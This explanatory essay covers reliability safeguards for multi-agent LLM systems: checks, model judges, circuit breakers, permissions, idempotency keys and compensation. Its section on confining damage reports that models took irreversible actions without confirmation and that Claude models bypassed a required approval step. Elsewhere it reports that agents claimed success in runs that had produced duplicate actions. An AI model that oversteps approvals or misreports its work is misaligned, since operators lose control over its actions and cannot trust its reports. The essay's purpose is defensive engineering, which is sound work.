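False alarms increase the agent's work more than they reduce its accuracy. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the agent does 12% more work and still succeeds 89% of the time. But correct steps are so much more common than wrong ones that only about one alarm in 12 is real, and a person investigating every alarm might soon stop taking them seriously. Judging a check requires both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, because a check that catches 90% of errors provides no benefit if it also rejects 90% of correct work.

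A retry may also repeat the mistake. Suppose 30% of the agent's errors come from misunderstandings that recur on every attempt. If the check has an independent 90% chance of catching the error each time, the agent resubmits the same wrong result until it passes, and it completes all 100 steps correctly only 69% of the time. If the check rejects that result every time, the agent never finishes the step. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes endless retries that cost $2,400 over a weekend, after a tool returned malformed data and the software did not stop.

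Limiting retries makes many recurring errors visible. If the agent may retry once and a second rejection sends the step to a person, that person sees 81% of the recurring errors. Error messages can also indicate whether a retry makes sense. *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026) proposes a standard field for this, which would allow a retry after a lost connection but not after a policy violation.

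### Rules, sources, models and people

An exact test is ordinary code that applies a fixed rule, for example that a refund can't exceed the price paid. It always gives the same result for the same input, but it catches only errors that someone anticipated. Comparing an output with a source, such as a product database, catches differences from the source but not mistakes in it. A second model or a person can judge work that no written rule covers, but both make mistakes, and a model may make the same ones as the model it checks.

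In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) compared rules and models on the same task. A scripted agent handled refund requests at a simulated support desk without mistakes. Software then altered one step in some of the runs, for example so that the agent issued a refund without checking that the customer was eligible. Mohammadi mixed the resulting 300 faulty runs with 100 clean ones.

| Check | Faulty runs caught | False alarms on clean runs |
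|---|---|---|
| Eight exact rules | 67% | 0% |
| Model with 14 billion weights, reading only the request and final reply | 61% | 33% |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% |
| Majority vote of three such step-by-step checks | 84% | 1% |
| Model with 8 billion weights, told to check every step | 99% | 100% |

Two-thirds of the faults left the final reply unchanged, so the model that read only the reply could not detect them. It flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the clean versions of the same runs just as often. When told to check every step, the same model caught all of these faults. The smaller model flagged every clean run, so a gate that relied on it would block all the clean runs and let through only a few faulty ones.

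The step-by-step check caught only 18% of the altered runs in which the final reply contained an invented promise, and the exact rules did not cover replies. The check raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At 3.6%, if 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half the alarms would be false.

Planted faults may be easier to find than an agent's own mistakes. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, model judges were tested on telling false claims of success from true ones in a suite of customer-service tasks. None scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, even when given the full task specification. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it evaluates, so rates measured on one agent may not hold for another. It recommends auditing a random sample.

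A check is also useless if nothing acts on its results. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. In one batch of conversations, the automatic gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that human review confirmed, and in another it caught none of 23 defects. A model judge had flagged many such problems. In 220 conversations it wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the cart or the order confirmation step. It had no category for these, so it filed 113 under "brand voice". Its scores had no effect on the gate anyway, because the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests.

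Human reviewers also raise false alarms. In a third batch, they raised 147 suspected issues, and a second examination confirmed 85 and refuted 22. Zhang and colleagues treated the confirmed findings as ground truth, so their study cannot measure what the reviewers missed.

### How a circuit breaker works

A check tests one result at a time, whereas a circuit breaker uses a component's recent results to decide whether to call it at all. Its states are named after those of an electrical circuit, in which current flows only when the circuit is closed.

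While a circuit breaker is closed, calls go through and software counts the failures. Once failures pass a limit, the breaker opens, and callers immediately receive an error or a substitute response instead of waiting for a component that is unlikely to answer. After a pause, the breaker allows a trial call. It closes if the call succeeds and stays open for another pause if the call fails. *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, gives example limits of 50% errors within 60 seconds or five timeouts in a row, with a trial call every 30 seconds.

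One successful trial is weak evidence of recovery. A component that still fails half its calls has a 50% chance of passing one trial, but only a 12.5% chance of passing three in a row. Requiring several successes makes the breaker less likely to restore traffic too early, but it also prolongs the interruption after a real recovery.

Most breakers count timeouts and error codes, so they miss wrong answers that arrive normally. In one of Paul and Nandy's incidents, a maintenance job rebuilt a company's document index with a different model from the one that encoded users' questions. The search tool still returned the usual number of documents, but most were irrelevant, and a language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. A breaker would have counted every request as a success. Paul and Nandy therefore recommend that breakers also count low quality scores,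 though breakers would then also count good results that were wrongly scored low.

### Confining the damage

Separate resource pools prevent a slow component from using up what others need. Suppose a service has 100 network connections and calls one tool five times a second. If each call takes one second, the tool occupies five connections. If calls start to take a minute, they could occupy all 100 connections after 20 seconds, and requests that never use the tool would fail as well. Capping the tool at 20 connections leaves 80 for everything else. In eight of ten timeout incidents in Paul and Nandy's collection, a single slow tool cut the whole system's output by 60% to 80% within minutes. Separate pools need more capacity, because one pool cannot use another's spare connections.

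Limited permissions reduce the harm a confused agent can do. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" could not have done so without permission to edit the user directory. An instruction in the prompt is a weaker safeguard. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes models that carried out irreversible actions without asking for confirmation, and Claude models that bypassed a required approval step. These examples come from 25 selected cases, so they do not show how often such failures happen, but they are a reason to enforce permissions in software outside the agent. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* suggests that staff should be able to revoke an agent's power to spend while letting it continue to read records and prepare drafts. It also warns that this override must not share a login service with the agent, or both may fail together.

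A narrow interface limits what one component can send another. In *Route Before Response* (2026), a customer-service model can choose only from a closed list of actions, and the software stops if the output does not fit. The model gets one chance to correct the format but may not change its choice. The software also keeps the original output, because corrections hid signs of confusion in Meyerson and colleagues' early tests. The model can still pick the wrong action, which another check has to catch.

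### The study of 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy's study is the broadest attempt here to measure and compare these safeguards. They collected 97 incidents from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. Each incident involved at least two AI components, had a documented cause, and either affected users or alerted the engineer on duty. They excluded incidents with external causes, such as cloud outages, unless the system's design had made the damage worse. Two researchers sorted the incidents into 23 failure types in five categories.

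| Where the failure began | Share of incidents | Most common type |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of documents | 25.3% | Outdated or mismatched search index |
| Generation of text | 20.7% | Invented content after poor retrieval |
| Tools | 19.3% | One slow tool delaying other components |
| Orchestration | 18.7% | Endless retries or deadlock |
| Integration | 16.0% | Errors when converting data between components |

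In 51% of the incidents, the output was wrong but passed every health check. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

To test the safeguards, the researchers built a system with six components, including a search tool, a language model and an orchestrator. They designed one fault for each of the 23 types and ran it 100 times with and without each safeguard. The breaker opened after five failures in 30 seconds and stayed open for 30 seconds. Quality gates checked whether the retrieved documents were similar enough to the question and whether the answer agreed with them.

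| Safeguard | Reported effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | A fault reached 0.4 components on average instead of 3.8 | Substitute responses while open |
| Quality gates | Caught 73% of silent degradation | 120 milliseconds per request |
| Separate resource pools | A fault affected 28% of simultaneous requests instead of 78% | 18% more memory at peak |
| Checks on meaning | Caught 81% of errors that passed format checks | 80 to 150 milliseconds |
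| Strictly typed interfaces | 92% fewer integration failures | 5 to 15 milliseconds per handover |

The 73% figure comes without a false-alarm rate, so it is impossible to calculate how useful the gates would be in practice. The gates may also have suited the test faults unusually well, because the same researchers chose both the faults and the safeguards. Documents had to score at least 0.62 for similarity. In the incident with the mismatched index, the average score had fallen from 0.78 to 0.41, so this limit would catch that fault easily but might miss a slower decline.

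The reported margins of error, such as plus or minus 4 points for circuit breakers, come from repeated trials on one system, so they do not reflect how much the effect would vary between systems. The trials also used one scenario for each type of fault, although some types caused several times as many real incidents as others.

The recovery times show most clearly how far the test system was from production. Combining at least three safeguards cut the average recovery time from 28.7 minutes to 8.4. But real silent failures took days just to detect, so even the unprotected test system must have found its faults far sooner than the companies did. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their baseline was weak, because it had monitoring but not the usual retries with increasing waits. One incident is also hard to accept as described. A threshold supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 and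 then failed an equality check, but standard 64-bit arithmetic stores both values as the same number.

The experiment is good evidence that the safeguards can stop the kinds of fault they target, but its percentages are a poor guide to how well they would work in another system. An operator can get a better estimate by running a gate on live traffic without letting it block anything, and having people examine a random sample of the results it would have passed and those it would have rejected. Paul and Nandy recommend this logging mode for services that cannot tolerate delays, though their main reason is to save time.

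### Recovery after an agent has acted

Checks and circuit breakers can stop the next action, but some actions have already happened by the time a failure is detected. Restoring a checkpoint does not undo them, and an agent that restarts from one may repeat an order it has already placed because the checkpoint does not include it.

Eurasia Review gives the example of a hospital's purchasing agent that orders supplies just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent gets only a timeout, as it would if the order had failed. If it tries again, the hospital buys the supplies twice, but if the order had failed and the agent gave up, the hospital would get none.

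The agent can safely retry an order, whether the first request was lost, completed or still on its way, if it attaches a unique code called an idempotency key. The supplier's software records the code with the order. If the same code arrives again, the software returns the original result without placing another order.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how well agents avoid duplicates with and without such identifiers. The agents worked with six simulated services, such as billing and email, while software injected faults. At first, only billing and one social network accepted identifiers. Li then changed the services so that every action that could create a duplicate accepted one. The table averages four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

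| What happened to the request | Duplicates under the original rules | Duplicates with identifiers available everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, but the confirmation was lost | 9% | 4% |
| Completed, but the service reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Half of a batch completed | 25% | 0% |
| Still in transit, completed later | 61% | 9% |
| Delivered twice by the network | 74% | 7% |

Before repeating an action, strong models usually checked whether it had already happened. Across six leading models, this kept duplicates to 0.5% when only the confirmation was lost. But a check finds nothing while a request is still in transit, just as if the request had been lost. Li proves that no policy based only on checking can both finish the task reliably and avoid duplicates, unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. Waiting longer helped only partly. When delays ranged from 40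 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking avoided duplicates and finished the task in 84% of runs. Identifiers attached by software did both in 94% of runs, in a fraction of the time.

Leading models duplicated 28% of the actions they could look up immediately but only 13% of those they could not look up at all, because they usually asked a person when they had no way to check. The agents reported success in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so their reports rarely revealed the error. Retrying the whole task would rarely have revealed it either, because in 96% of pairs of runs with the same fault, either both runs produced a duplicate or neither did.

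Identifiers prevent duplicates only if the agent sends the same one with the first request and any retry, and the receiving service recognizes it. When agents in Li's test reused the original identifier for a late request, none of 432 retries caused a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without an identifier. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested small models on 12 business tasks, with and without a lost confirmation. The agents completed 84% of runs when nothing was lost, but when the confirmation was lost, they recovered in only 47% of the runs they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying caused duplicates in 53% of runs. Adding identifiers lowered this only to 45%, because just three of the 12 tasks used a service that recognized them, though those three had no duplicates.

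Services may also delete old identifiers and then treat a retry as a new request. *RetryBench* (2026) scores whether a retry was justified separately from whether it did harm, because an unjustified retry sometimes causes no duplicate by luck.

### Compensation and its limits

If a duplicate or mistaken action has gone through, a compensating action may repair some of the damage, as when a shop refunds a double charge. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that do this. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and, after a failure, runs these actions in reverse order. STRATUS divides work into short transactions and has a separate agent undo any that fail. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that SagaLLM relies on a language model to find the right compensating action, so the repair may itself be wrong.

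Compensation is itself an action, so it can also fail. A refund request may time out, leaving the agent unsure whether the customer has received the money. Other agents may also have acted on the mistake in the meantime. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that undoing one agent's work may then require coordinating with the others. When a compensation fails, the software in *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) records the failure and alerts a person instead of trying to compensate for it.

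Some actions cannot be fully reversed. Refunding a double charge restores the money but doesn't undo a rent payment that bounced because of it. Nobody can unsend an email, make readers forget a published message, or recover a deleted file that had no backup. *Rebooting Microreboot* sorts actions by whether software can safely repeat them, reverse them automatically, compensate for them with a prepared procedure, or do none of these. Its scheme blocks actions in the last group unless a person authorizes them separately. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on long-running agents offered any way to roll back changes.

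Designers can delay irreversible actions instead of trying to undo them. In *Cordon* (2026), an agent can edit local files freely, but the software holds emails, payments and other external actions until the whole piece of work passes a check. If the check fails, the software restores the files and discards the held actions. This works only if later steps do not need the result of a held action, such as a booking number.

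When the outcome of a tool call remains unclear, the agent has to choose whether to gather more evidence, wait, continue with other parts of the task, or hand over to a person. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, gave two models 58 such cases in total. Software blocked any proposed action that might cause a duplicate or another violation. With this protection alone, the models verifiably completed nine cases. When a planning program also advised them on the next action, they completed 30. The program had been given the possible delays and outcomes, which a real operator often would not know. The remaining cases were left unresolved or handed to a person, who might not respond before the deadline.

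### When the safeguard is the fault

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued that adding safeguards can make accidents more likely. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarizes his argument that accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and a change in one part quickly affects many others (tight coupling). Perrow held that redundant safety devices add to the complexity that causes these accidents. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

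Researchers on high-reliability organizations reply that some complex, hazardous operations, such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers, have very few accidents. They credit a shared priority on safety, a culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and extensive redundancy. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticize both these researchers and Perrow, whom they treat as the two prominent schools on how organizations affect safety. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers reduced coupling by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. Against Perrow, they point out that engineers can also make systems safer by simplifying them.

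A circuit breaker can open by mistake and block calls to a healthy component. Suppose the component receives ten calls a second and fails 1% of them at random, an average of three every 30 seconds. Under Paul and Nandy's setting, five failures in 30 seconds open the breaker. Chance alone produces at least that many in about 18% of 30-second periods, so the breaker would open within three minutes on average and then refuse about 300 calls. At least 15% of calls would fail, compared with 1% without the breaker. At one call per second, mistaken openings would be days apart, so a test with light traffic could easily miss the problem.

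Perrow's theory fits the failures that a shared circuit breaker might cause. AWS advises operators to store the breaker's state where every agent can read it, so that each agent doesn't have to discover an outage for itself. But one wrong reading then cuts off all the agents at once. If they all switch to a backup, they may overload it. An agent may also mistake the breaker's substitute response for real data. Li measured a similar effect with another common safeguard, software that automatically retries failed requests, which cut the share of runs that completed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%.

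Remedies from high-reliability research would also help. An operator who reviews every opening, including those that caused no complaints, would notice that the component was healthy. AWS recommends rehearsing failures every quarter. But a review can only happen after the first wrong opening, and a rehearsal reveals the problem only if it includes realistic traffic and a healthy component.

Simplification addresses the cause of wrong openings. If the breaker opened at a 50% error rate instead of after a fixed number of failures, the healthy component would practically never trigger it. Looser coupling reduces the harm from any wrong openings that remain. A wrong opening only delays agents briefly if they can hold their requests for 30 seconds, but it can destroy hours of work if they abandon the task at the first refusal.
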